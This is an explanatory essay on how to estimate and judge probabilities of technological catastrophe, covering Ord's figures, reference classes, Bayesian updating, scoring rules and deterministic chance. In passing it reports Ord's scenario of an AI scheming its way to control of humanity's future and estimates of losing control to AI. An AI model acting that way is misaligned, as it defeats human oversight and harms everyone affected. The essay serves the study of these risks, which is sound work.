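# Assessing the probability of technological catastrophe when information is limited

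## What is being estimated and why it is hard

Some technologies could kill a large share of humanity, though none has yet done so. Researchers and forecasters estimate the probability that one of them will. They usually consider nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence, but they have also assessed particle colliders. In an often-quoted estimate from *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 6.

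Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, asked Ord how seriously people should take the figure. He called it his best guess at the chance that humanity fails to get through the century with its potential intact. It assumes that people will respond as the dangers become clear; if they mostly keep ignoring them, his guess is about 1 in 3. Much of the total comes from AI whose aims differ from humanity's (1 in 10) and from engineered pandemics (1 in 30). He puts nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and asteroids and comets at 1 in a million.

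The AI figure is the product of two guesses: a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than themselves this century, and a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. Ord does not claim that the evidence in his book is enough to compel a reader to accept these numbers. He distinguishes them from figures such as the rate of asteroid impacts, which he calls "the numbers you can stand by".

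It is not obvious what would make an estimate of 1 in 6 right or wrong. The estimate implies that the century will probably end without a catastrophe, but it also allows for one. A single outcome cannot contradict any probability strictly between 0 and 1, so if the estimate is wrong, it must be wrong because of something other than the outcome.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. It is technological if something people have built or engineered causes it. This excludes asteroids and volcanoes, though they are useful comparisons because they have left a record. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

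The second half of that definition is needed because, as Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, extinction alone misses outcomes that seem similarly bad, such as a nuclear war that leaves survivors permanently at subsistence level or a regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. But permanence is hard to establish. If the definition depends on how much value the future actually loses, someone living just after such a takeover could not be certain that it was an existential catastrophe, since the dictatorship might turn out to be short-lived. Ord dates the event to the point of no return rather than to the deaths that follow, so on his definition the century could end with most people alive even though the catastrophe had already happened.

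Whether two estimates conflict also depends on their definitions and deadlines. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. It also reports forecasts by AI systems, from a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, that put the chance of AI killing around a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. These estimates conflict because if AI killed everyone by 2036, it would also have killed a billion people by 2050, so the first event cannot be more probable than the second. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI is compatible with the project's figures because it covers a whole century and includes outcomes that need not kill anyone.

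### Why the usual evidence is missing

Someone estimating the probability of a technological catastrophe can't use three methods that are available for estimating how often a pump fails: counting the failures of similar pumps, running the same design on a bench until it breaks, and comparing the estimate with what happens afterwards.

Researchers cannot estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe by counting past cases, because there are none. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about existential hazards. They quote Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions do not allow experimental verification, "at least not more than once". Researchers can use data on smaller events, such as laboratory infections in the case of an engineered pandemic, but the estimate then depends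 heavily on how they extrapolate from the small event to the large one. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the risk from influenza research that used the same simple model but differed by a factor of more than ten million. The absence of past catastrophes is also less reassuring than it seems, because if humanity had died out, nobody would be here to observe it.

The technology changes while people study it. When Ord wrote his book, the leading work towards general AI consisted of game-playing programs that learned by trial and error to beat an opponent. His main scenario, in which an AI schemes its way to control of the future, fitted such systems. Five years later, in his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord noted that the field had moved on to language models, which learn from human writing and are not inherently agents, so the old scenario no longer directly applied.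 But he gave no new estimates. He had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none had changed that much.

An estimate can also change the risk it describes, because people who take a threat seriously may act to reduce it. Beard and colleagues therefore generally read risk estimates as assuming that mitigation continues at its current level, and they suspect that this assumption overstates the danger. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 already allows for a stronger response, so it isn't directly comparable with estimates that assume current mitigation.

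No one can check a forecast of extinction after the event. The psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with vague predictions by tying them to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting, which Harford calls "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the prediction is that everyone will die. Ord told Axios, in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic*, that humanity mostly learns through trial and error, but it could not try again after extinction. To get around this, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook also forecasts smaller losses, starting from a billion pounds or a thousand lives, in the hope that people can learn something from these about the larger ones.

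### Frequency, chance and credence

"Probability" has several meanings, and the 1 in 6 looks different under each.

A frequency is a proportion in a set of cases. If a die has come up three in 100 of 600 rolls, the frequency of threes is 1 in 6. Frequencies are a good guide to probability for dice, but a poor one for events that happen only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains that a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair or biased it is. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. It also applies to estimating the probability of a technological catastrophe in the coming century, because the century will happen only once.

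A chance is a probability that exists in the world regardless of what anyone knows or thinks. In the standard example, a radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. Since a single atom can have a chance of decaying, on this reading a single century might have a chance of catastrophe.

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a statement, between 0 and 1. If a tossed coin has landed and is hidden under a cup, someone who has not looked can have a credence of 1/2 in heads, even though the outcome is already settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups frequency and chance together as physical notions. It also distinguishes credence from the degree to which a body of evidence supports a statement, regardless of who believes it.

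Ord's probability of an AI catastrophe is a credence, which he derives from a second, hypothetical one. In Wiblin and colleagues' interview, he imagines the probability that someone better informed than anyone alive would give. He does not know that figure, so he spreads his estimate over a broad range and takes the average. If he thought the informed figure was equally likely to be 1% or 19%, for example, his own estimate would be 10%, though he would be sure that better information would change it substantially.

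### Choosing a reference class

People usually start on an unfamiliar case by finding similar past cases. These form the reference class, and the base rate is how often the event occurred within it. But any case belongs to many possible reference classes. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) describes how the probability of an event can change depending on how one classifies it.

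Even for asteroids, where the data are good, the estimated risk depends on how it is calculated. According to figures Ord gave Wiblin and colleagues, an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hits the Earth in about one century out of 1.5 million. But astronomers believe they have found all the asteroids of that size on nearby orbits, and none is on course to hit within a hundred years. If the reference class is centuries with a mapped sky, the risk for the next century falls to perhaps a hundredth of the average. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) cites a third estimate, by Jean-Marc Salotti, who used the record of lunar impacts to put the chance of an extinction-level hit in the next century at about 1 in 300 million.

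For advanced AI, the choice of comparison is much wider. Among the new technologies of the past two centuries, the base rate of human extinction is zero. Ord instead bases his worry on the relationship between humans and animals such as orangutans, whose future now depends on a species with greater cognitive abilities. The data don't show which comparison is right.

The reference class problem remains when we switch from frequencies to credences. Hájek argues that each of the main interpretations of probability faces some version of it. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) frames the real question as which objective considerations should constrain a person's credences. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical methods help when making many predictions at once but cannot solve the problem for an individual case.

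### Updating on evidence

Bayes' rule governs how a credence should change when evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds, the probability of a statement divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 1 in 6 is odds of 1 to 5:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a statement is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the statement is true divided by its probability if the statement is false.

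Two people can see the same event, agree on what it means and reason correctly, yet still disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe because they started with different estimates. For example, one person starts at Ord's 1 in 6 and a sceptic at 1 in 1,000, before a serious accident happens with some new technology. Both think such an accident had a probability of 0.6 if a catastrophe will happen this century and 0.2 if it will not (the figures are invented), which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. The first person's odds rise from 1:5 to 3:5, a probability of 0.375. The sceptic's rise from 1:999 to 3:999, a probability of about 0.003. Their estimates still differ by a factor of more than 100.

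Bringing the sceptic to about 0.2 would take five independent pieces of evidence of that strength, and by then the first person would be at 0.98. With enough evidence, the starting points stop mattering. But Beard and colleagues observe that evidence about existential risk is sparse, so priors carry disproportionate weight, and Ord likewise accepts that there may be too little evidence to bring everyone to the same estimate. The likelihoods are also hard to estimate. No record exists of how often accidents precede a catastrophe of this kind, so the 0.6 would have to be a judgement too.

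### Grading a forecast

When events repeat, people can check forecasts against outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives a certain probability happen about that often. If she gives a 1 in 6 chance of rain on each of 60 days, it should rain on about 10 of them. Calibration alone takes little skill, because someone who knows the climate can be perfectly calibrated by giving the average chance of rain every day, without distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

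Scoring rules measure both things together. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the forecast is 1 in 6 and the event does not happen, the score is (1/6 − 0)², or about 0.028. The logarithmic score, in the version where lower is better, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. In the same case it is −ln(5/6), or about 0.18.

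| Stated probability | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 0.028 | 0.694 | 0.18 | 1.79 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | about 0 | 0.999998 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

Both scores are proper, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true credence. If she believes the probability is 1 in 6 and says so, her expected Brier score is 0.139; if she says zero to sound reassuring, it is 0.167, which is worse. When the event does happen, the Brier score is almost the same for a forecast of 1 in 1,000 as for one of 1 in a million, while the logarithmic score is twice as large for the second forecast.

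Forecasts of extinction can only ever be scored while extinction has not happened. The lower probability then always gets the better score, whether or not it was the more reasonable estimate.

### Where the views part

People disagree about what a probability of technological catastrophe refers to. It may describe only how confident the person stating it is, or it may estimate a chance that exists in the world. The second interpretation has to account for the possibility that the future is already fixed. In that case, an imagined predictor that knew the full state of the world and its laws would assign only probabilities of 0 or 1.

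A separate dispute is whether evidence can narrow the reasonable answers to one figure, or at least to a useful range, or whether it leaves people as far apart as the two in the example above. If they remain that far apart, one might look for the people who are best at such judgements, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did when it put the question to proven forecasters and subject experts. That helps only if someone can show that skill at questions whose answers can be checked carries over to forecasting a catastrophe that may leave no one alive to check the answer.

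How an estimate will be used also matters. Ord thought it would be almost irresponsible to write a book about these risks without numbers, because readers could not tell whether "serious" meant one in a million or something much higher. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned instead with officials who restrict what other people may do based on such a number and then have to explain to them where it came from.

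## What an ideal predictor would say

### Laplace's argument

The idea of a predictor that knows everything goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, in English 1902), he starts from the principle that nothing happens without a cause, so the present state of the universe is the effect of its previous state and the cause of the next one. He imagines an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and that can do the necessary calculations. For this being, he writes, "nothing would be uncertain". It would correctly give the probability of a catastrophe this century as either 0 or 1.

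Laplace thought astronomy gave people a faint idea of what an ideal predictor could do. In 1456 a comet with a long tail terrified people across Europe, who took it for a sign of divine anger. Halley later recognised it as the comet of 1531, 1607 and 1682 and predicted that it would return around the end of 1758. Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun around the start of April 1759, which was roughly right. The comet was just as regular in 1456, but people did not yet know what determined its path.

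Laplace believed that everything else is as regular as the orbits of the planets. He thought an air molecule's path is just as strictly determined, and seems different only because we cannot calculate it. He concluded that probability depends partly on what we know and partly on what we don't.

The argument assumes determinism, which physics may not support. Ismael (2011), in *A Modest Proposal About Chance*, notes that physicists expect the probabilities in quantum mechanics to survive in any later theory, although some have had success with a deterministic alternative. If that expectation is right, even an ideal predictor would have to answer some questions with a probability between 0 and 1. This section still assumes determinism because an estimate such as "10%" is hardest to defend in that case.

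### What "10%" describes

If the future is already fixed, a catastrophe either will or will not happen this century, and the figure of 10% describes only the forecaster's uncertainty.

Gallow's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* gives an example that seems to support this conclusion. Diaconis and colleagues built a machine that controls a coin toss so precisely that a coin placed heads up always lands heads up. Nobody who knows how the machine works would give heads a probability of 50%. A coin tossed by hand may start with exactly the same position and speed, and the only difference is that nobody knows what they are.

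Laplace's own example has three urns, A, B and C, one containing only black balls and the other two only white ones. Someone who knows nothing more should say that the probability of drawing a black ball from C is 1/3. Someone who knows that A contains white balls should say 1/2, and someone who knows that both A and B do can be certain that the ball will be black. The contents of C are the same in each case, and all three people are right given what they know.

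Some answers are still better than others. If someone who knows nothing more about the urns says 1/2, other people can point out the mistake without looking inside C. So the number describes the forecaster's evidence and how well she has reasoned from it, which others can check, and not merely how worried she feels. Laplace did accept that two people might reach different results from the same data on complicated questions, because the reasoning is so delicate.

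Better evidence can also enormously change the odds a predictor gives for the same event. Laplace calculated that someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years should bet 1,826,214 to 1 that it will rise tomorrow. He added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what makes it rise.

Gallow doubts that probability is only a matter of ignorance. A casino caught using a loaded die couldn't credibly claim that the die was fair because nobody knew about the weight. Whether the die is fair seems to depend on how its mass is distributed, not on what anyone knows. Philosophers disagree about whether such physical facts amount to real chances in a deterministic world. Either way, the example shows that a forecaster has physical facts to investigate as well as her own state of mind.

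### Three predictors

"What would an ideal predictor say?" is ambiguous, because at least three different predictors could serve as the ideal.

The complete predictor is Laplace's intelligence, which knows the full state of the world and the laws of nature. If determinism is true, it assigns every event a probability of either 0 or 1.

The ideal predictor has only the evidence available today but draws every correct conclusion from it. It has read every accident report, design document and scientific paper, and it notices at once if a footnote in one undermines an assumption in another. It doesn't know the results of future experiments, so it will usually give a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

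The best achievable forecaster is a real person or team who uses the best methods and spends as much time as is reasonable. This forecaster has read some of the accident reports but probably missed the footnote.

A real estimate should try to match the ideal reasoner's, because the complete predictor's answer, though more useful, depends on facts that nobody can get. Ismael makes a similar point by comparing several quantities that might guide belief. A probability based on all of history, including the future, would never mislead anyone, but nobody could find out what it was. A probability based only on the history of Australia before 2001 would ignore things that people know. She concludes that belief should follow the probability given all the information that is in principle available now, which excludes information from the future.

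In a deterministic world, it is too generous to let an ideal predictor know the complete past, because that already fixes what will happen. A forecaster can only aim to say what follows from the part of the past that people have evidence about. Ismael observes that deterministic laws are little help by themselves, because infinitely many futures are possible given the laws and what we know, and the laws do not determine how to divide one's confidence among them.

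The best achievable forecaster, unlike an ideal one, could exist, but using that forecaster as the target would make the best team's mistakes correct by definition. Suppose every leading expert on a new technology has overlooked the same design flaw. An estimate that also overlooked it would match theirs, and someone who found the flaw and raised her estimate would move away from the target. The best achievable forecaster is still the fairer standard for deciding whom to blame for a bad estimate, since nobody can reason perfectly, and is the only one of the three whom anyone can consult.

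Some philosophers doubt that today's evidence would lead even an ideal reasoner to a single figure. The examples below assume that it would.

### Why not just answer 0 or 1?

If the right answer is always 0 or 1, an estimate of 10% is certain to be off. It might seem better to choose 0 or 1, since either could be exactly right.

A forecaster is assessing ten independent cases, such as ten new technologies, and has evidence that supports a 10% credence in a serious accident for each. The table gives the expected Brier and logarithmic scores per case for four ways of forecasting. Lower scores are better on both measures.

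| Forecaster | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete predictor | 0 | 0 |
| Says 10% every time | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Says 0% every time | 0.10 | infinite |
| Picks one case at random, says 100% for it and 0% for the rest | 0.18 | infinite |

A forecaster who says 10% every time gets a penalty of 0.81 one time in ten and 0.01 the other nine, for an average of 0.09. A forecaster who always says 0% gets no penalty nine times in ten and a penalty of 1 the other time, for an average of 0.10.

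The forecaster who picks one case as the accident does worst, even though her answers look most like the complete predictor's. They are all 0 or 1, and they include about the right number of accidents. The case she picked has a 90% chance of being safe, and each of the nine she called safe has a 10% chance of an accident, so she can expect 1.8 errors in ten cases, or 0.18 per case. On the logarithmic score, a single error made with certainty gives an infinite penalty, and she has about a 96% chance of making at least one.

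So copying the form of the complete predictor's answers makes a forecast worse. The complete predictor scores 0 because of what it knows, and a real forecaster can get closer to that score only by learning more. Suppose she finds evidence that separates the ten cases into five with a credence of 2% and five with a credence of 18%. The average is still 10%, but her expected Brier score falls slightly, from 0.09 to about 0.084.

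The same holds for a single case, because both scores are proper whether or not the outcome is already fixed.

### Being unsure about a probability

People often say they are unsure what the probability of a catastrophe is. This makes more sense if the probability is the degree of belief an ideal reasoner would have given the evidence, because someone can be unsure what the evidence supports. If the probability is only their own degree of belief, the statement sounds odd, as though they were unsure how unsure they are.

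Suppose you are 80% sure that an ideal reasoner would give a catastrophe a probability of 1%, and 20% sure that it would say 46%. If you would adopt its answer on learning it, your own credence now should be the weighted average:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 46% = 0.8% + 9.2% = 10%

Laplace used the same rule. In one of his examples, an urn contains two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. The urn must therefore contain either one ball of each colour or two white balls. Two white draws had a probability of 1/4 in the first case and 1 in the second. Laplace treats the two cases as equally likely at the start, so they now have probabilities of 1/5 and 4/5. The probability that the next ball is white is 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1, or 9/10. That is the right answer for someone who hasn't looked inside the urn, even though someone who had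 looked would say either 1/2 or 1.

In the same way, you can be right to say 10% even if you are certain that the ideal reasoner would not. Reporting 1%, the ideal reasoner's probable answer, would ignore the other possibility, which accounts for 9.2 of your 10 percentage points.

Someone who is sure that the ideal reasoner would say 10% would accept the same bet on the catastrophe as you would, but you would differ in two important ways.

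One difference is that more thinking could change your credence but not hers. If you worked out what the evidence supported, your credence would move from 10% to either 1% or 46%. It would therefore make sense for you, but not for her, to pay for a good analysis before making an expensive decision. It would also make sense for you to concentrate on the argument for 46%, because halving your probability that the evidence supports that figure would lower your credence from 10% to 5.5%.

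The other difference appears when the same uncertainty applies many times. Suppose the 10% is for a single decade, and the ideal reasoner would give the same figure, whatever it is, for each of the next ten decades and treat the decades as independent. The person who is sure of 10% should then put the probability of at least one catastrophe during the century at 65%. You should put it at only 28%, because you think it 80% likely that the ideal reasoner's figure is 1% for every decade. Someone who knew only that you both said "10%" could not tell that your probabilities for the century should differ.

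Ord averages in the same way, but he imagines a better-informed person with more evidence than the ideal reasoner and less than the complete predictor. If you averaged over the complete predictor's possible answers, a credence of 10% would mean that you were 10% sure it would say 1 and 90% sure it would say 0. That is true of everyone with a credence of 10%, so it doesn't show how well supported the figure is. The ideal reasoner is more useful because people with the same credence can be more or less sure what it would say.

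### Could anyone do the calculation?

An ideal reasoner has to see everything that follows from its evidence, which may be more than any physical being could do. In *Longtermism and Computational Complexity*, Kinney uses this limit to criticise longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to effects on the far future. He accepts that if a sufficiently terrible event is possible, people should give up a lot to prevent it, but he doubts that they can tell which terrible events are possible.

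He represents a theory of the world as a belief network, which is a set of true-or-false statements joined by arrows. An arrow from "a laboratory stores a dangerous virus" to "the virus escapes" means that the probability of the escape depends on whether the laboratory stores the virus. The statements with arrows pointing to a statement V are its parents, and the probability of V is a weighted average over all the combinations of true and false among them:

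P(V = true) = Σ P(V = true | parents = π) × P(parents = π)

where π stands for one such combination. The formula is simple, but the parents have parents of their own, often shared, and the work can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

In 1990 Cooper proved that even deciding whether a statement in such a network has a probability above zero is NP-hard. If the conjecture P ≠ NP is true, as most specialists believe but nobody has proved, no method can do this for every network in a time that grows only as a polynomial in the number of statements. Kinney argues that checking whether a probability exceeds a given threshold is just as hard.

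Approximation helps only in some cases. Dagum and Luby showed that random sampling can quickly estimate a probability to within a chosen margin, but only if the forecaster has no observations to account for. Once she does, no comparably fast method works for every network. They later found one for networks in which every combination of statements is possible, but a forecaster who uses such a network has already assumed that every catastrophe is possible.

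High precision also takes a long time. Each time the forecaster halves the margin, the calculation takes four times as long. In Kinney's illustration, an estimate with a margin of 0.05 takes one minute, while one with a margin of 0.0001 would take about 174 days. By the same arithmetic, a margin of one in a million would take more than 4,700 years.

Kinney concludes that people should put more effort into modelling and less into forecasting. He trusts climate models because scientists can run them and compare them with data, and he accepts that people know what nuclear weapons would do. He is much more sceptical of surveys that ask AI researchers when machines will outperform people, because the answers aren't based on a well-tested model.

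Readers of the post objected that forecasters use small models with a few variables, because a network too large to compute would not give them an answer. Cooper's theorem does not address whether such small models predict well, which is the question that matters. Kinney replied that someone could certainly build a small network that includes an AI catastrophe, but he did not see why the result would justify an expensive bet.

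Others thought the argument applied too widely. Nobody can compute all the consequences of saving a drowning child either, yet Kinney recommends that sort of help over preventing speculative catastrophes. He answered that people should be sceptical when an event has never happened and nobody has a well-developed model of what would produce it, and that this is more often true of long-term predictions. That position is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on Cooper's theorem.

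One reader compared catastrophes with elections. An election can turn out in endlessly many detailed ways, but forecasters group them by winner and give each candidate a probability above zero. Kinney pointed out that grouping outcomes does not guarantee that every group has a probability above zero. If someone tosses a fair coin infinitely many times, the results can be grouped into those with finitely many heads and those with infinitely many, and the first group has a probability of zero. He thinks elections are easier because people understand how votes produce a winner. The reader agreed that people understand advanced AI much less well, but thought they still understood enough to give a catastrophe a probability above zero. This seems right to me only if we don't conclude much from "above zero", since 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 are both above zero and the decision may depend on which is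 closer to the true probability.

Cooper's theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that any particular question about a catastrophe is hard. But it does show that the ideal reasoner is more than a careful person with extra time. Kinney suspects that when someone gives an event a positive probability, the figure may contradict her other beliefs in ways she cannot detect. A forecaster who says 10% is partly guessing the result of a calculation she cannot do, which is one reason to be unsure what the ideal reasoner would say.

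### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a complete predictor can fail if it has to announce its predictions. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), Ismael considers a device that does the opposite of any prediction it receives. An example would be a lamp that stays off if it receives the prediction "on" and lights up if it receives "off". Any prediction given to the lamp will be false, even though the lamp follows deterministic laws and an observer who kept quiet could predict it perfectly.

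People who read a risk estimate can behave like the lamp. Suppose officials will take precautions if a published estimate is 5% or higher, and that the precautions reduce the risk from 10% to 1%. Publishing any figure of 5% or higher then lowers the risk to 1%, and publishing any lower figure leaves it at 10%, so no figure a forecaster publishes can be accurate.

A more gradual response allows an accurate figure, but not a very useful one. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and falls by half a percentage point for every point in the published estimate. Publishing 10% reduces the risk to 5%, and publishing 5% reduces it to 7.5%. Only an estimate of about 6.7% matches the resulting risk. But officials deciding how much to spend need to know that the risk is 10% if they do nothing, and they can't see this from the 6.7% figure alone.

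Forecasts can also make an event more likely, as when a prediction that a bank will fail leads its customers to withdraw their money.

In informal notes on forecasting, Nottingham describes someone who estimates the probability of an event she wants, finds it too low, makes a better plan and estimates again. The estimate rises with each plan, so it means little unless she specifies which plan it assumes. Nottingham concludes that "forecasts should be indexed by policies to be coherent". Nottingham also makes the stronger claim that anyone who understands something well enough to predict it confidently should be able to change it. A reader replied that he could confidently predict tomorrow's sunrise but could not stop it. This objection does not affect the weaker conclusion, which matters only for events that people can influence, including technological catastrophes.

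The forecaster in the example can avoid the problem by publishing two figures: 10% if the officials do nothing and 1% if they take precautions. Both remain accurate whatever the officials decide. If she also thinks there is a 70% chance they will take precautions, her overall credence is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10%, or 3.7%. Ord did something similar when he gave a separate, higher figure for a century in which people mostly keep ignoring the dangers.

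The precautions can still be useful in Laplace's deterministic universe, because the officials' decision, though itself caused, is one of the causes of what happens next. A complete predictor might give the catastrophe a probability of 0 because it knows that someone will publish a warning and that the officials will act on it. If the officials heard this prediction and relaxed their precautions, they would remove the reason it was true. Kinney's rule that nobody should pay to prevent an event that will not occur is wrong in this case, at least as he words it in ordinary language, because paying to prevent the event is the only reason it will not occur.

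Stating the assumed response also lets people judge the forecast fairly afterwards. If the officials take precautions and nothing happens, an estimate of 10% may look like a false alarm unless the predictor made clear that it was the probability without precautions. Nobody has found out what would have happened in that case.

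## Whether a deterministic world can contain real chances

If determinism is true, Laplace's complete predictor would give every catastrophe a probability of 0 or 1. A credence of 10% can still be reasonable, because it reflects what the evidence supports. But some probabilities also seem to be facts about the world. A roulette wheel lands on red about half the time whatever the gamblers believe. If a catastrophe had a chance of this kind, an estimate of 10% could be wrong even if the forecaster reasoned perfectly from her evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether such chances can exist in a deterministic world.

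### The Principal Principle

The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, connects chance with credence through a rule he calls the Principal Principle. If you are sure that the chance of an event is x, your credence in the event should also be x, whatever else you know, as long as your other evidence is "admissible". In symbols:

C(A | X and E) = x

Here A is the event, X is the statement that its chance at a given time is x, and E is the admissible evidence. C is any set of credences someone could reasonably have before seeing any evidence.

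Lewis's example is a coin that someone will toss at noon. You are sure that the chance of heads is 50%, so your credence in heads should be 50%. Then you learn that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. If you somehow remain sure that the chance is 50%, your credence should stay at 50%, because the earlier tosses are relevant only as evidence about the chance. But if a reliable witness tells you after noon that the coin landed heads, your credence should rise almost to 100%. Her report is inadmissible because it is direct evidence about the outcome.

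Under the same principle, people who don't know the chance should average the possible chances, weighted by their credence in each, just as they would average an ideal reasoner's possible answers. If your credence is 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%, your credence in heads should be 62%. If catastrophes have chances, an estimate such as Ord's could be an average of this kind.

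Chances in Lewis's sense also change over time. He imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% when she enters, 26% after half an hour of bad luck and 78% at 11:45. Once she gets there, it stays at 100%. The chance of a catastrophe this century would likewise rise and fall as the century went on.

### Why determinism seems to leave only 0 and 1

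The principle depends on what information counts as admissible. As a rule, Lewis admits all information about the past, including every detail of the coin and its surroundings, "no matter how hard it might be to discover". He also admits information about how chances depend on past events. So the chance of an event is the credence a reasonable person would have after learning the complete history of the world so far and the full theory of how chances depend on that history.

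In a deterministic world, that person could work out whether the event will happen, so her credence would be 0 or 1. By the Principal Principle, the chance is 0 or 1 too.

Lewis thought that real coin tosses could involve chance, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance. Gallow thinks the coin-tossing machine of Diaconis and colleagues shows that Lewis was wrong. If chance events among molecules had much effect on a toss, the machine could not make the coin land heads every time. So even if physics is indeterministic at the smallest scale, that indeterminism doesn't explain why the chance of heads is 50%.

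Schaffer argues more broadly in *Deterministic Chance?* that chance must connect in the right way with credence, possibility, time, intrinsicness, laws and causation, and that in a deterministic world only a function with the values 0 and 1 can do so. List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, restate his requirements and show how three of them lead to this result. The first is a version of the Principal Principle. The second is that an event can have a chance above zero only if it is still possible given the past and the laws. In a deterministic world only one future is possible, so every other future has zero chance. The third is that only events not yet settled can have a chance between 0 and 1, and in a deterministic world the past has already settled everything.

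List and Pivato find it less clear what follows from the other three. These are that exact copies of a situation have the same chances, that laws determine the chances, and that causes raise the chances of their effects (in a version they adapt from Luke Glynn).

Anyone who accepts these requirements and counts the complete microscopic past as evidence has to accept Schaffer's conclusion. Those who disagree start from how scientists use probability. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, argues that sciences other than fundamental physics have probabilistic laws even if the world is deterministic, and that the probabilities in these laws do everything a chance should do.

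### A wheel on which people agree

Henri Poincaré developed a way to get probabilities from deterministic processes, now called the method of arbitrary functions. Gallow illustrates it with a simplified roulette wheel that has 36 equal pockets, alternately black and red. If the wheel starts at speed v and friction slows it at a constant rate d, it turns through a distance of v²/2d before it stops. The starting speed therefore determines the colour, but a tiny change in speed is enough to change it. On a spin of about ten turns, a 0.14% increase in speed carries the wheel one pocket further.

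Someone's beliefs about the spin can be drawn as a curve, or density, showing how probable it is, per turn, that the wheel will stop at each distance. Let w be the width of each coloured band, in turns, and let V be the total variation of the density, which is the sum of all its rises and falls. Now pair each red band with the black band next to it. The wheel can be more likely to stop in one than in the other only if the density changes across the pair, and the two probabilities differ by at most w times that change. Over all the pairs, the differences add up to at most wV. Since red and black have a total probability of 1, the probability of red can differ from 1/2 by no more than half of this:

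|P(red) − 1/2| ≤ wV/2

Each band on Gallow's wheel is 1/36 of a turn wide. If the density has a single peak no higher than 0.1 per turn, it rises by at most 0.1 and falls by at most 0.1, so V is at most 0.2. The probability of red then differs from one half by at most (1/36 × 0.2)/2, which is less than 0.3 percentage points.

So people can disagree almost completely about the spin and still agree about the colour. Suppose one gambler is sure the wheel will make between 10 and 20 turns and thinks every distance in that range is equally likely. Another expects about 30 turns, with a bell-shaped density whose standard deviation is 4 turns. The second gambler is more than 99% sure the wheel will go further than the first thinks possible. Both densities peak at no more than 0.1 per turn, so both gamblers must put the probability of red between 49.7% and 50.3%.

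The method's name is misleading, because the density cannot be completely arbitrary. A third gambler who is certain that the wheel will stop on red might have a density of 0.2 per turn on every red band between 10 and 20 turns and zero on every black one. Her density rises and falls 180 times, which gives a total variation of 72, so the formula places no limit on the probability of red.

Poincaré pointed out that even for a density like the third gambler's, the probability of red approaches 1/2 as the number of pockets grows without limit. Others have let the friction fall to zero or the speed rise to infinity. Gallow does not think these limits help. A wheel spinning close to the speed of light would fuse with the air and vaporise, and real croupiers spin slowly, so it is unclear why we should learn anything about their wheels from the limit. He concludes that an account of chance has to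 explain what is wrong with the third gambler's density.

### Which beliefs should go in

Myrvold (2010), in *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances*, uses Poincaré's method to define epistemic chances, which are compatible with deterministic laws. An epistemic chance depends partly on reasonable beliefs about how a process starts and partly on the physics that turns the start into an outcome. Reasonable beliefs about the start can differ, but the physics removes most of those differences from the probabilities people assign to the outcome.

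Robertson and Franklin (2024), in *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry*, explain one of Myrvold's later examples, in which a ball moves repeatedly according to a fixed rule. The rule drives the ball towards the edges, and whenever the ball is in the wide zone, its next move takes it to the narrow zone, which is half as wide. If the hand that places the ball shakes by only a nanometre, then after 32 moves the ball is more likely to be in the narrow zone than in the wide one, despite the difference in width. People who start with quite different beliefs reach nearly the same answer, provided that their probability densities are "not too wiggly".

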